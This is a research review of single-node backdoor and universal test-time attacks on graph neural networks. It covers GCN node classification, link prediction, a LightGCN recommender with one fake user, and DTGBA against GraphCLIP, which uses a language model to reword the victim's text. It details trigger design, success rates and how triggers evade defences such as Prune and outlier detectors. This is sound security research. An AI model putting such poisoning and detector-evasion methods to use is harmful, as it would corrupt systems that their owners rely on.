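The experiments used two-layer GCNs on two citation graphs, Cora and PubMed, and two social networks, BlogCatalog and Flickr. In the social networks, the features are keywords or tags that users posted. This Flickr graph is different from the one Dai and colleagues used. Each model was trained on 10% of the nodes and tested on 80%. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASRs) across target classes, each averaged over five runs.

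| Dataset | Possible features | Clean accuracy | Budget $q$ | ASR, GB-FGSM | ASR, closed form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlogCatalog | 8,189 | 72% | 200 | 83–95% | 82–95% |
| BlogCatalog | 8,189 | 72% | 400 | 94–99% | 93–99% |
| Flickr | 12,047 | 60% | 50 | 90–97% | 89–97% |
| Flickr | 12,047 | 60% | 200 | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| Cora | 1,433 | 84% | 50 | 68–97% | 65–97% |
| Cora | 1,433 | 84% | 100 | 89–99% | 87–99% |
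| Cora | 1,433 | 84% | 200 | 96–100% | 94–100% |
| PubMed | 500 | 85% | 1 | 71–89% | 73–89% |
| PubMed | 500 | 85% | 10 | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| PubMed | 500 | 85% | 30 | 100% | 100% |

GB-FGSM was the strongest method overall, but the closed form was never more than 3 points behind, so ignoring the ReLU weakens the attack very little on these networks. The closed form took about a thousandth of a second, compared with up to 12 seconds for GB-FGSM. GB-IG was the weakest. On Cora's hardest target class, it reached 80% with 100 features and 78% with 200, and the 200-feature result varied widely between runs.

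These budgets are hard to judge without knowing how many features an ordinary node has. The standard Cora files contain 49,216 word entries for 2,708 papers, or about 18 words per paper. A trigger node with 50 words has nearly three times as many as the average paper, and one with 200 has eleven times as many. An inspector could find either node by sorting the papers by word count, so the near-perfect results on Cora are little evidence of how well a concealed node would work.

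Chen and colleagues plot the ASR against the budget and mark the average number of features on each graph. They conclude that a trigger node with an average number of features is enough to attack most nodes. On Cora, this may be only barely true. In a separate experiment with no stated budget, a trigger with one link succeeded on 46% to 60% of nodes, depending on the target class. These rates are lower than GB-FGSM's at 50 features, so the budget was probably closer to the average.

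By feature count, PubMed looks much better for the attacker, since its papers have about 50 words each and ten were enough for an ASR of 98% or more. However, *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) notes that PubMed's features are TF-IDF weights, which are higher for words that are frequent in a paper and rare elsewhere. These weights are usually well below 1. Chen and colleagues treat all features as binary and mention no conversion. If they kept the original weights, a trigger feature set to 1 would be much larger than most genuine values, which might explain why a single feature worked on at least 71% of nodes. The trigger node would then be unusual because of the size of its values, which a feature count doesn't measure.

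### Well-connected victims and extra links

Chen and colleagues divided the nodes into four equal groups by degree (number of links) and found that the average minimum budget for attacking a node rose with its degree, as expected from the neighbour weight. They suggest that an owner could protect important nodes by giving them more links.

The attacker can add links too. Chen and colleagues compared a trigger node linked only to the victim with one also linked to the victim's neighbours, across six target classes per graph:

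| Dataset | ASR, linked to the victim | ASR, linked to the victim and its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| BlogCatalog | 62–94% | 90–100% |
| Cora | 46–60% | 66–87% |
| Flickr | 73–87% | 84–98% |

They also conclude that a trigger could work without a direct link to the victim, but this comparison does not test that, because the victim is linked in both columns.

The gain on Cora is larger than expected from the neighbour weights. For a victim with 50 neighbours that have three links each, the extra links raise the trigger's two-layer weight from 0.05 to 0.19. For a victim with only three such neighbours, which is closer to the Cora average of about four links, the weight falls from 0.22 to 0.20. The extra links also reduce the appeal of using a single node. BlogCatalog users have 66 links on average, so attacking one of them this way means adding dozens of links.

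### An attacker who cannot read the model

Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the dataset but not the model. This attacker trains a substitute with different starting weights, data splits and layers, then calculates the trigger from the substitute's weights.

Without access to the real model, the ASR on BlogCatalog ranged from 42% to 77% with 200 features and from 59% to 89% with 400, depending on the method and target class. With access, the same methods reached 82% to 95% with 200 features and 92% to 99% with 400. For one target class, losing access cut the ASR of GB-FGSM with 200 features from 95% to 54%. Doubling the budget raised it only to 75%, so an attacker who doesn't know the model needs a more conspicuous node to recover even part of the loss.

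The trigger transferred better on Cora, where the ASR was 44% to 93% with 50 features and 65% to 99% with 100. (Three of the four results for the second target class at 100 features are identical to results for the first, which looks like a copying error, but the ranges are the same without them.) Models trained separately on the same data evidently learn similar links between words and classes.

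### The co-occurrence filter

The basic methods pick the most effective features without considering how odd they look together. To make the trigger less noticeable, Chen and colleagues add a co-occurrence filter, which allows a feature into the trigger only if it has appeared with at least one of the victim's features somewhere in the original graph. They report that the filter hardly reduced the attack success rate (ASR).

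The filter is more lenient than the test by Zügner and colleagues that inspired it. In the earlier example, a word that had appeared only with the very common word "model" failed that test, but would pass here because one shared appearance is enough. Chen and colleagues also do not check the trigger's features against each other, although an inspector would probably look there. A node with 50 words contains 1,225 pairs, and the attack chose those words for their effect on the model.

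Filtering also conflicts with using a universal trigger. The permitted features depend on the victim, so a filtered trigger made for one victim may break the rule when the attacker links it to another. Similarly, the attack in *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* generates new trigger features for each victim because a fixed trigger's features can clash with those of the nodes around it.

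A trigger that passes the co-occurrence filter could still fail a similarity check, because the filter does not require it to share any words with the victim. For two nodes with binary features, cosine similarity is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of their word counts. If the victim has 18 words and the trigger has 50, they must share three words to reach 0.1, the lowest cut-off in Dai and colleagues' Prune defence, and 15 to reach 0.5. A trigger with 200 words cannot exceed 0.3 even if it contains every word the victim has.

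Chen and colleagues did not run that check, use an outlier detector or attack a defended model. They leave robust networks to future work. *Attack Graph Convolutional Networks by Adding Fake Nodes* had already trained a network to distinguish fake nodes from real ones and updated the attack to fool it. The filter may well make the trigger's words more plausible, but the experiments do not show that an inspector would miss the node.

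### Whether this is a backdoor

Chen and colleagues call their attack a "backdoor", but it doesn't fit common definitions of the term because it plants nothing in the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines backdoor attacks as requiring control of both training and test data. It separately lists universal evasion attacks, which use one change at test time to fool a model on many inputs. *Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey that Chen and colleagues cite, also defines backdoor attacks as interfering with some stage of training.

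Dai, Zhu and Luo (2020) had already described a very similar attack under a different name in *A Targeted Universal Attack on Graph Convolutional Network*. Their attacker also reads the weights of a fixed model and looks for one change that makes the model assign any victim node to a chosen class. The attacker controls a few genuine nodes from the target class, links two fake nodes to each, and switches on up to 25 features across the fake nodes, one at a time, by almost the same procedure as GB-FGSM. The attacker then links a victim to the genuine nodes, so the fake nodes' features reach the victim in two steps.

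With one genuine node and two fake ones, the attack success rate on Cora ranged from 13% to 70%, depending on the target class. With three genuine nodes and six fake ones, it averaged about 83% over Cora, Citeseer (another citation graph) and PubMed. Dai, Zhu and Luo excluded nodes of the target class from these figures. They classify their method as an evasion attack.

Chen and colleagues justify the name by noting that the trigger is reusable and the label is chosen in advance. Both reasons apply equally to Dai, Zhu and Luo's attack, as does a third, that the trigger does nothing until the attacker links it to a victim. Chen and colleagues also motivate their work with dishonest suppliers who insert backdoors into models, but anyone who can read the weights of a model from an honest supplier could carry out their attack.

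The name "backdoor" has better support in work that defines a backdoor by its effect. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue that models, like software, can have vulnerabilities that nobody put there on purpose. They define a model as having a backdoor if it is accurate on clean inputs and one fixed way of altering inputs sends most of them to a chosen class without changing how a person would classify them. They found 315 such "natural backdoors" in 56 normally trained image and text models. For instance, adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews could change how one clean model classified 90% of them. Chen and colleagues' trigger seems to fit this definition, since the victim's own content does not change.

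The two kinds of weakness still differ in practice. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the trigger of a planted backdoor is meant to work on any model trained on the poisoned data. The attacker can choose it before the model exists. Chen and colleagues have to calculate their trigger from the model's weights, and it is less effective on other models. An owner who discovers a planted backdoor can remove the poisoned data and retrain. Retraining would probably not help against Chen and colleagues' trigger, because the substitute-model results show that separately trained clean models share much of the weakness.

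*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that universal attacks can achieve the same effect as simple planted backdoors without changing the model. Chen and colleagues' attacker needs less power than one who poisons training data, in that they don't have to change the model. "Universal test-time attack" is a more accurate name for this than "backdoor attack". Clean accuracy doesn't drop because the model is fixed, so the result does not show that an attacker could plant a backdoor without reducing clean accuracy.

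### A new node for each victim

An attacker who does not need a reusable trigger can tailor the injected node to each victim node. In *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, Tao, Cao and colleagues (2021) add one node with one link at test time and count any wrong label as a success. Their first method, OPTI, optimises the node's features and link together, separately for each victim. The link may go to the victim or one of its neighbours.

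On Citeseer, which has binary features, OPTI made the model misclassify 95% of nodes when the new node could have up to the maximum number of features found on a genuine node. Limiting it to the average number, about 32 words according to *Feature-Attention Graph Convolutional Networks for Noise Resilient Learning* (2019), reduced this to 87%. The clean model already misclassified 22% of the test nodes, so the attack with the average limit added 65 percentage points.

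This is stronger evidence than the Cora results that one node with an ordinary number of features can be enough. But the goal is easier, because any wrong label counts as a success. The attacker also has to design a new node every time.

Tao, Cao and colleagues also ran a control that Chen and colleagues did not. They copied the features of a random genuine node into the new node. Across three datasets and three types of network, the networks mislabelled 8% to 30% of victims, compared with 7% to 24% without the new node. Simply gaining a neighbour therefore causes few extra errors, and most of the attack's success comes from choosing the features and the link.

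OPTI needs about 1.2 seconds per victim. Their second method, G-NIA, trains a neural network to produce the node directly, in about 0.0025 seconds, and still caused 86% of Citeseer test nodes to be misclassified. When one node had to target three nearby victims at once, the rate fell to 64%, even though the attacker could add more links. Tao, Cao and colleagues suggest that binary graphs are harder to attack because the feature budget is small.

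Binary features also made it harder to attack an unknown model. The attacker designed nodes on a GCN and used them against two other types of network. On graphs of Reddit posts and Amazon products, whose features are continuous, at least 94% of victims received a wrong label. On Citeseer, whose features are binary, the figures were 36% and 29%, compared with 21% and 20% without an attack. Chen and colleagues' triggers did better on unknown models, but those models were also GCNs, and the triggers had larger budgets.

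Victim-specific attacks can also aim for a chosen label. *Single Node Injection Label Specificity Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) does this with one node for one victim, without reading the model's weights, and describes this as an evasion attack. *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020) gives an approximate closed-form solution for the injected node's features, but calculates them for a particular victim.

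Fitting an injected node to its victim is not enough to conceal the node. Tao, Cao and colleagues judged G-NIA's nodes undetectable because two-dimensional plots of four attacks showed the injected node among genuine ones. In their later camouflage study, outlier detectors found nearly all of G-NIA's nodes.

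## Experiments on poisoned link prediction and recommendation

Changing a model's training can lower its clean accuracy, which cannot happen when the model is fixed. Sun and colleagues test a single trigger node in this setting for link prediction, and Li and colleagues do so for recommendation. Both attacks connect the trigger node to many others, which weakens its influence on each and can make it easier to find.

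### A trigger node made of rare features

In Sun and colleagues' attack, the attacker can read and alter the training graph but knows nothing about the model. The attack works on graphs with binary features. The attacker links a trigger node to selected unlinked training pairs and marks those pairs as linked. The trigger node is given the features that the fewest nodes have. The attacker selects the pairs whose two nodes have the fewest features in total, because the trigger's features should have more influence on nodes with few of their own.

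The poisoning rate is the number of chosen pairs divided by the number of nodes in the graph, so 1% on Cora means 27 pairs.

The experiments used four models. GAE, the basic design, uses a two-layer GCN to compute a vector for each node and scores a pair of nodes by the inner product of their vectors. VGAE draws each node's vector from a learned distribution. ARGA and ARVGA extend GAE and VGAE with a network that pushes the vectors towards a fixed distribution. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASRs) across the four models, with each rate averaged over five runs. CS and Physics are larger academic graphs, with about 18,000 and 34,000 nodes.

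| Dataset | ASR, 0.2% poisoning | ASR, 1% poisoning | ASR, 1% poisoning and a smaller feature budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 75–95% | 88–99% | 66–96% (3 features) |
| Citeseer | 96–98% | 99–100% | 70–99% (7 features) |
| CS | 88–96% | 94–99% | 65–91% (14 features) |
| Physics | 93–99% | 97–100% | 69–98% (17 features) |

The last column uses 0.2% of the possible features. The other two apparently use 1%, which is 14 features on Cora and 84 on Physics. ARVGA was the hardest model to attack in almost every test, and its ASR was only 65% to 70% when the attack used 0.2% of the features.

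Clean performance hardly changed. On Cora with 1% poisoning, the backdoored models' AUC differed from the clean models' by at most 1.3 points, and the largest difference was an improvement. Raising the poisoning rate from 0.2% to 5% increased ARVGA's ASR on Cora from 75% to 95% without a clear effect on AUC. The theory predicts little change in clean performance when the trigger is easy to separate from clean data, as it is here because few genuine nodes have the trigger's features. However, AUC would not show whether a model predicts too many links.

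(The CS results at 2% and 5% poisoning are nearly the same as those for Citeseer, and several match to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. The table leaves them out.)

When Sun and colleagues poisoned random pairs instead of selected ones, the ASR stayed about the same on Cora and Citeseer but fell on CS and Physics. They explain that most nodes in Cora and Citeseer, the smaller graphs, have few features, so random selection finds suitable pairs there.

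### Comparisons with other triggers

Sun and colleagues compare their attack with *Link-Backdoor* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2022), which adds two fake nodes and joins them to the target pair with up to five links. The attacker starts with random links, then uses the gradients of a trained model to decide which links and features to switch on or off, and repeats this as the model trains on the poisoned data.

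On Cora, Sun and colleagues list an ASR of 81% to 93% for Link-Backdoor and 88% to 99% for their own attack. They copied the Link-Backdoor results from its original paper, which used a higher poisoning rate of 10%. The higher rate probably doesn't put Link-Backdoor at a disadvantage, because Zheng and colleagues found that it worked best at about 5% to 10% on four of their five datasets. Zheng and colleagues' attacker could also read the model, which Sun and colleagues' attacker cannot do.

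The definition of success favours Sun and colleagues, though, because they count all unlinked pairs with the trigger, while Zheng and colleagues count only pairs that a clean model classifies correctly. If a clean model links 30% of unlinked pairs by mistake and the trigger works on 70% of the others, the ASR is 79% by Sun and colleagues' definition and 70% by Zheng and colleagues' definition.

*Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reimplemented the single-node attack and compared it under equal conditions with Link-Backdoor and a new attack. The new attack gives each target pair its own trigger node, a "bridge" linked only to the two nodes of that pair. To set the bridge's features, the attacker counts how often each feature occurs on the two nodes and their neighbours. The attacker then switches each feature on with a probability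 that is higher for more common features and at least 30% for any feature that occurs at all. The attacker poisons the pairs that a stand-in model scores as least likely to be linked.

The table shows the range of ASRs over the same four models.

| Dataset | Rare-feature node, Sun and colleagues | Rare-feature node, reprogrammed | Link-Backdoor | Bridge nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88–99% | 88–92% | 77–83% | 91–94% |
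| Citeseer | 99–100% | 89–93% | 81–85% | 92–94% |
| CS | 94–99% | 73–84% | 55–65% | 81–88% |
| Physics | 97–100% | 63–71% | 34–56% | 77–79% |

The rare-feature node still outperformed Link-Backdoor on every model and dataset, which supports Sun and colleagues' main comparison. But on Physics its attack success rate was 26 to 36 points lower than they had reported. The order of the models also changed, and ARVGA was now the easiest to attack on Cora, CS and Physics.

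Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the single-node attack's poor results to the trigger's rare features, which do not fit the nodes around it. A simpler explanation may be the choice of pairs, which they list as random for this attack. If they also programmed it that way, they left out the selection step, which Sun and colleagues had found to matter most on CS and Physics. Their models also used vectors four times as long as those of Sun and colleagues. Until someone repeats the test with the original selection, the near-perfect results on the large graphs are uncertain.

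*Clean-label backdoor attack on link prediction task* (Mo, Xu and Xing) reports an attack success rate of up to 97.7% at a 5% poisoning rate, without using false labels. Its triggers are subgraphs, so the result is not evidence about single-node triggers.

### What a shared neighbour does by itself

Some of these successes may have little to do with poisoning. The trigger node gives the pair a common neighbour, which is a standard sign of a missing link. Two friends of the same person are more likely than strangers to know each other. *Pure Message Passing Can Estimate Common Neighbor for Link Prediction* (2023) shows that message passing can estimate how many neighbours two nodes share. *Link Prediction with Untrained Message Passing Layers* (Qarkaxhija, Wegner and Scholtes, 2024) reports that the inner products of nodes' vectors reflect the paths between the nodes even without trained weights.

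A short calculation shows why. Let $z_u$ and $z_v$ be the vectors of the pair before the attack, and suppose the trigger adds the same vector $c\,w$ to both. Here $w$ depends on the trigger's features and the model's weights, and $c$ is the trigger's two-layer neighbour weight. Then

$$(z_u + c\,w)\cdot(z_v + c\,w) = z_u\cdot z_v + c\,w\cdot(z_u+z_v) + c^2\lVert w\rVert^2$$

This leaves out the ReLU, the slightly lower weight of the old neighbours, and the features that $u$ and $v$ pass to each other through the trigger. The last term is positive whatever features the trigger has. If the model predicts a link whenever the probability exceeds 0.5, the inner product only has to be above zero. Unrelated nodes often have nearly perpendicular vectors, so their inner product is close to zero and a small addition may be enough to make the model predict a link.

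Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that many attacks succeed only narrowly. On Cora, these four models gave successfully attacked pairs an average probability of only 0.59 to 0.63. Even a version of the attack that used random links and features copied from random genuine nodes had an attack success rate of 66% to 77% on Cora after poisoning.

Poisoning strengthens the attack by making $w$ longer, since doubling the length of $w$ quadruples the last term. The model can do this by increasing its weights for the trigger's rare features, which has little effect on genuine nodes. Sharing the trigger among more nodes counteracts this by reducing $c$. For a node with three old neighbours, $c$ is about 0.14 if the trigger has two links and about 0.013 if it has 54, so $w$ would have to be about ten times as long to have the same effect.

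The obvious control is to attach the trigger to the same node pairs and test a model trained on clean data. Sun and colleagues do not report this control, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues do for their bridge nodes. Poisoning the training data raised the ASR by only about 5 to 9 percentage points compared with attaching the bridges at test time alone. On Cora, where the full attack reached 91% to 94%, a clean model must have linked roughly 82% to 89% of the attacked pairs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the trigger is robust, but it also means that their attack mostly exploits an ordinary weakness of link prediction at test time and that the backdoor adds little. By contrast, poisoning added 58 points in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with Twitter accounts.

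The result doesn't carry over directly to Sun and colleagues' trigger, which is a node with rare features. A bridge links two nodes and has features they are likely to share, so it makes their vectors more alike even in a clean model. The rare-feature node has many links, which dilute its effect, and a clean model has few examples of its features to learn from. This trigger probably depends more on poisoning, but how much more is unknown.

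### How visible the trigger is in link prediction

Sun and colleagues call their attack stealthy because it uses one node and a low poisoning rate, and hardly changes the AUC. They did not run a detector, and the trigger node is unusual in at least two ways.

The first is the trigger's number of links. On Cora, 27 poisoned pairs give it up to 54 links, while the average paper has four. On Physics, 345 pairs give it up to 690, compared with an average of 14. The actual numbers may be lower because the selection rule favours pairs that share nodes. A paper with very few words scores low when paired with any other such paper, and eight papers form 28 pairs. Unless many papers have the same number of words, the 27 pairs on Cora would involve between 8 and 28 papers, which would still give the trigger at least twice the average number of links. Sharing nodes also creates another oddity, because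 the attacker marks every chosen pair as linked. If the pairs come from only eight papers, the graph gains a tight cluster of short papers that almost all cite one another and the trigger.

The trigger's features could also expose it. On Cora, the trigger has 14 words and the average paper has 18, so a word count would not reveal it. Words that are rare in the whole graph make the trigger easy for the model to learn, but they are unlikely to occur in the papers it links to, especially if those papers have few words. The cosine similarity across most of its edges is then zero, which makes the trigger easy for an inspector to find, and Dai and colleagues' Prune defence would cut such edges first.

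Bridge nodes avoid the first problem because each has only two links, but there are many of them. Poisoning 1% of the training links adds about 46 bridges on Cora and 2,100 on Physics. Their features match those of nearby nodes better, though each bridge may have too many. On Cora, a typical pair and its neighbours include about ten papers. If these contain 100 different words, and each word has at least a 30% chance of appearing on the bridge, the bridge will have at least 30 words on average, well above 18.

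This also makes an experiment on Citeseer harder to interpret. Wang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the bridges' features with random ones, and the ASR fell by about 10 points, which they attribute to the loss of homophily. But the random version had only as many features as an average node, so part of the drop may come from having fewer features. In a separate test, raising the minimum probability from 10% to 40%, which adds features, increased the ASR from 91.5% to 93.7%.

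Wang, Zhang and colleagues say that basic anomaly detection would find Sun and colleagues' trigger, but they do not test this. Their two-dimensional plot shows their own bridges scattered among genuine nodes, but such plots are weak evidence of concealment, as the case of G-NIA showed.

Even so, link prediction may suit a concealed trigger better than node classification does. The attacker wants the two nodes to look alike, and a trigger node that resembles both helps, whereas in node classification the trigger has to resemble its victim and also push it towards another class. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' results fit this idea, since their bridges were at least as effective as the reprogrammed rare-feature node in nearly every test.

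### One fake user in a recommender

Li and colleagues describe their attack as the first backdoor in a graph-based recommender system, and no single-node follow-up seems to have appeared. They attack LightGCN, which learns a starting vector for each user and item instead of using input features. Its layers work like a GCN's, but without self-loops, weight matrices or the ReLU, and a node's final vector is the sum of its vectors from all layers.

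The attacker chooses a group of target users and 20 items to promote. A small neural network, the generator, takes the average of the 20 items' vectors and produces the vector of one fake user. The attacker links this user to all 20 items. The generator and the recommender train together on a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{trigger}} + \beta L_{\text{limit}} + \gamma L_{\text{rec}}$$

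Each loss compares two scores. If one item should rank above another and leads by $x$, the penalty is $-\ln\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. This comes to 0.69 for a tie, 0.13 for a lead of 2 and 2.13 if the item trails by 2. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the recommender's ordinary loss, which ranks items a user has interacted with above others. Without the terms that discourage large weights, the other two are

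$$L_{\text{trigger}} = \sum -\ln\sigma(\hat r_{ts} - \hat r_{tp}), \qquad L_{\text{limit}} = \sum -\ln\sigma(\hat r_{tp} - \hat r_{tn})$$

where $\hat r_{ts}$ is target user $t$'s score for promoted item $s$, $p$ is a competing item of the same kind, and $n$ is an item of another kind.

Suppose the attacker wants to promote 20 science-fiction novels to science-fiction readers. The trigger loss ranks these novels above other science fiction once the fake user is in place. As a side effect, it pushes science fiction in general away from its readers, who start to see cookbooks even before the attack. The constraint loss, $L_{\text{limit}}$, counters this by keeping science fiction above cookbooks for these readers.

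Li and colleagues measured how often the promoted items appeared before the trigger was inserted. Without the constraint loss, their exposure was 22% to 49% lower than in a clean recommender, depending on the dataset. Adding the constraint loss narrowed this gap to 5% to 16%. A seller of these items might notice the lower exposure sooner than the system's owner would.

The joint training also means that the attacker has to train the recommender or supply it ready-made. Li and colleagues write that a backdoor attack leaves the training procedure unchanged, but their method adds two losses to it. Someone opening a new account could not choose the fake user's vector either, because LightGCN normally learns it.

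### Reach and cost of the fake user

The table compares the attack with AutoAttack, the strongest older method in the study, which adds 10% fake users. "Reached" is the access rate, and "coverage" refers to the top ten recommendations.

| Dataset | Reached, one fake user | Coverage, one fake user | Reached, AutoAttack | Coverage, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 100% | 71% | 81% | 56% |
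| Gowalla | 99% | 92% | 87% | 77% |
| Amazon | 99% | 87% | 82% | 64% |
| MovieLens | 100% | 89% | 85% | 65% |

These results are strong for one node, but AutoAttack and the other older methods only add fake users to the data, while Li and colleagues' attacker also shapes the model. The comparison therefore does not show that one fake user is more effective than thousands under equal conditions.

Li and colleagues state that the hit rate falls by no more than 5% when the trigger is present. Their figures allow a check:

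| Dataset | Clean hit rate | Hit rate with backdoor and trigger | Drop in points | Part of the drop before the trigger goes in | Relative drop | Relative drop, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.3412 | 0.3245 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 4.9% | 26% |
| Gowalla | 0.5322 | 0.4997 | 3.25 | 1.65 | 6.1% | 30% |
| Amazon | 0.2013 | 0.1709 | 3.04 | 1.59 | 15.1% | 31% |
| MovieLens | 0.7605 | 0.7324 | 2.81 | 1.21 | 3.7% | 31% |

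The limit holds when the loss is measured in percentage points. Relative loss matters more when the clean hit rate is only 0.20, and by that measure Amazon's recommendations lose about three times as much as stated. On three of the four datasets, about half of the loss or slightly less occurs before the trigger is inserted, so the backdoor itself causes that part. One fake user still does far less damage than AutoAttack.

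The reported hit rates look too high. MovieLens has 454,011 interactions by 20,982 users, or about 22 per user, and Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the data for testing. That leaves about 4.3 test items per user, so the average share of hits among 20 recommendations cannot exceed 0.22, yet the reported value is 0.76. For Gowalla, the maximum is 0.34 and the reported value is 0.53. Li and colleagues may have counted training interactions as hits, used a different formula from the one they print, or averaged over unusually active users. Comparisons between methods may still be valid if all the values were calculated the same way.

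An average over all users could also hide the effect on target users, whose top 20 has less room for other items. Separate hit rates for target users and everyone else would show how much target users lose.

### Larger triggers and the fake user's profile

Li and colleagues also tried giving each promoted item its own trigger, a fake user linked to 0, 5, 11, 15 or 20 fake items. Larger triggers raised coverage slightly but reduced the hit rate considerably. Even with no fake items, using a separate fake user for each of the 20 promoted items gave a substantially lower hit rate than using one shared fake user.

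Li and colleagues blame the damage on false information spreading through message passing and on interference between the triggers. Message passing alone seems unlikely to do this much damage, because 20 fake users are less than 0.1% of the users in each dataset. The joint training may be a larger cause, since the recommender has to adapt to 20 different triggers instead of one. They could separate the two effects by adding the extra fake users only after training.

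The shared fake user's 20 links are inconspicuous, since the average user has 22 on MovieLens, 34 on Gowalla and more than 50 on Yelp and Amazon. Its vector may be easier to detect. On Gowalla, the average item has 25 users, and the fake user would account for only about 5% of the weights in such an item's first-layer sum. To move 20 items to the top of almost every target user's list, the fake user probably needs a vector much longer than a genuine user's, unless training has made the items very sensitive to it. None of the three losses directly limits the vector's length, and Li and colleagues do not report it. An owner who can read the model could look for an unusually long vector by sorting the users by vector length.

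Li and colleagues judge stealth by the hit rate before the attack and by plots of the items' vectors, and they leave detection to future work. They don't report what the same fake user would do in a clean recommender, so we don't know how much of the success comes from the backdoor. After the attack begins, its effect may be easier to notice than the fake user, because the same 20 items suddenly fill 71% to 92% of the top ten places for a whole group of users. An owner who tracks how often the system recommends each item would see the jump and could then look for accounts linked to all 20.

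## Experiments on graph models that use language models

In Li and colleagues' attack, the attacker sets the fake user's vector directly. Xue and colleagues designed an attack called DTGBA for text-attributed graphs, where the attacker can choose only a node's words. Their results are the main evidence that a single trigger node can work against a graph foundation model, but DTGBA also edits the victim's own text.

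### The two victim models

DTGBA's main victim model is GraphCLIP, which has one encoder for text and one for graphs. In pre-training, GraphCLIP learns to give a subgraph and its written summary similar vectors, so it can classify a node by comparing it with written descriptions of the labels.

The attacker can tamper only with the prompt that GraphCLIP adds to the nodes' features. This prompt is a single vector, so it has little capacity to encode a backdoor. Prompt tuning also uses few examples. On Cora, five per class amounts to only 35 labelled nodes.

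G2P2, the other victim model, instead inserts the prompt before the words of each label description, which changes the labels' vectors but not the nodes'.

### How DTGBA builds its trigger

The attack works as follows:

1. A large language model rewrites the victim node's text. Its instructions are to keep the meaning but make the text look as if it belongs to the target class, for instance by swapping in synonyms or rephrasing one sentence.
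2. The attacker collects texts from existing nodes in a pool.
3. A small neural network maps the reworded text and all the pool texts to new vectors. The pool texts closest to the victim's text in this new space become the trigger nodes.
4. If there are several trigger nodes, a second network decides which of them to link to each other. Only one of them, the bridge node, links to the victim.

The second network is unnecessary when the trigger is a single node, so the attacker only has to learn which genuine text to place next to each victim.

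Training alternates between the prompt $p$ and the weights $\theta$ of the two small networks, while the large language model stays fixed:

$$\min_{p}\; L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda L_{\text{bkd}}, \qquad \min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{bkd}} + L_{\text{neg}} + L_{\text{homo}}$$

| Loss | What lowers it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{clean}}$ | Clean nodes get their correct labels | Clean accuracy |
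| $L_{\text{bkd}}$ | Nodes with the trigger get the target class | Attack success |
| $L_{\text{neg}}$ | A node's graph vector changes when the trigger goes on | Both, by making triggered and clean nodes easier to tell apart |
| $L_{\text{homo}}$ | Nodes linked by a trigger edge have similar features | Concealment from Prune |

(Xue and colleagues print $L_{\text{neg}}$ as minus the cosine similarity of the two graph vectors. Minimising that would pull the vectors together, so the minus sign is presumably a slip.)

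Their pseudocode copies every labelled example and adds the trigger to the copy. The prompt therefore receives as many triggered examples as clean ones, and only λ controls how much weight the triggered ones have.

$L_{\text{neg}}$ and $L_{\text{homo}}$ conflict, and the conflict is most limiting with a single trigger node, as with UGBA. Here, however, the attacker can also move the victim's vector by rewording the text.

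A trigger node whose text is copied from a real node should get past readers and outlier detectors, but a search for duplicates would easily find it. The attacker can avoid this, as Xue and colleagues suggest, by linking the victim to the existing node that the text came from, which adds one edge and no node.

The attacker also needs control over the victim's text. Anyone can create an account that follows someone else, but normally only an account's owner or a paper's author can rewrite its text. DTGBA is therefore better suited to getting one's own fake account or paper misclassified than to attacking a stranger's.

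### One trigger node against three

The table shows the results on GraphCLIP with five labelled examples per class. WikiCS is a graph of Wikipedia articles on computer science, and History is a graph of history books sold on Amazon. Each entry gives the attack success rate (ASR), then the clean accuracy, both as percentages.

| Dataset | Clean model's accuracy | Three trigger nodes | One trigger node | Fall in ASR (points) | λ, three nodes | λ, one node |
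|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 70.66 | 94.35 / 68.87 | 84.43 / 68.82 | 9.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| CiteSeer | 71.75 | 93.94 / 69.66 | 79.11 / 69.40 | 14.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| WikiCS | 71.42 | 86.13 / 68.25 | 77.56 / 68.36 | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| History | 48.38 | 98.32 / 48.52 | 71.99 / 48.86 | 26.3 | 1 | 0.1 |

With one trigger node, the ASR is 72% to 84%, and clean accuracy falls by at most 3.1 points. With ten examples per class, the one-node ASR rises to 88% on Cora, 83% on WikiCS and 77% on History, and the gap between the one-node and three-node ASR narrows slightly.

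Xue and colleagues changed λ along with the trigger size (last two columns), so the fall in ASR could come from the smaller trigger, the lower weight on the backdoor loss, or both. Triggered examples get half of the total weight when λ is 1, but only 9% when it is 0.1. The ASR fell by 9 to 10 points on Cora and WikiCS, where λ was halved, and by 15 and 26 points on CiteSeer and History, where λ was cut to a tenth. This suggests that the weight matters, but four datasets are too few to establish it, and they differ in other ways.

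Xue and colleagues say they chose λ to keep clean accuracy close to that of a clean prompt, and they attribute the lower ASR partly to this choice. They also argue that more trigger nodes form a pattern that such a small prompt can recognise more easily. If a single node needs the lower λ to preserve clean accuracy, the table is a fair comparison and the smaller trigger is weaker. This would fit the theory, in which a heavy weight on the backdoor loss reduces clean accuracy most when triggered and clean inputs overlap. But if one node with a λ of 1 would have kept the same clean accuracy, the ASR in the table is lower than one node can achieve. Testing both trigger sizes at the same values of λ would settle the question, but the paper contains no such test.

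### UGBA with one node

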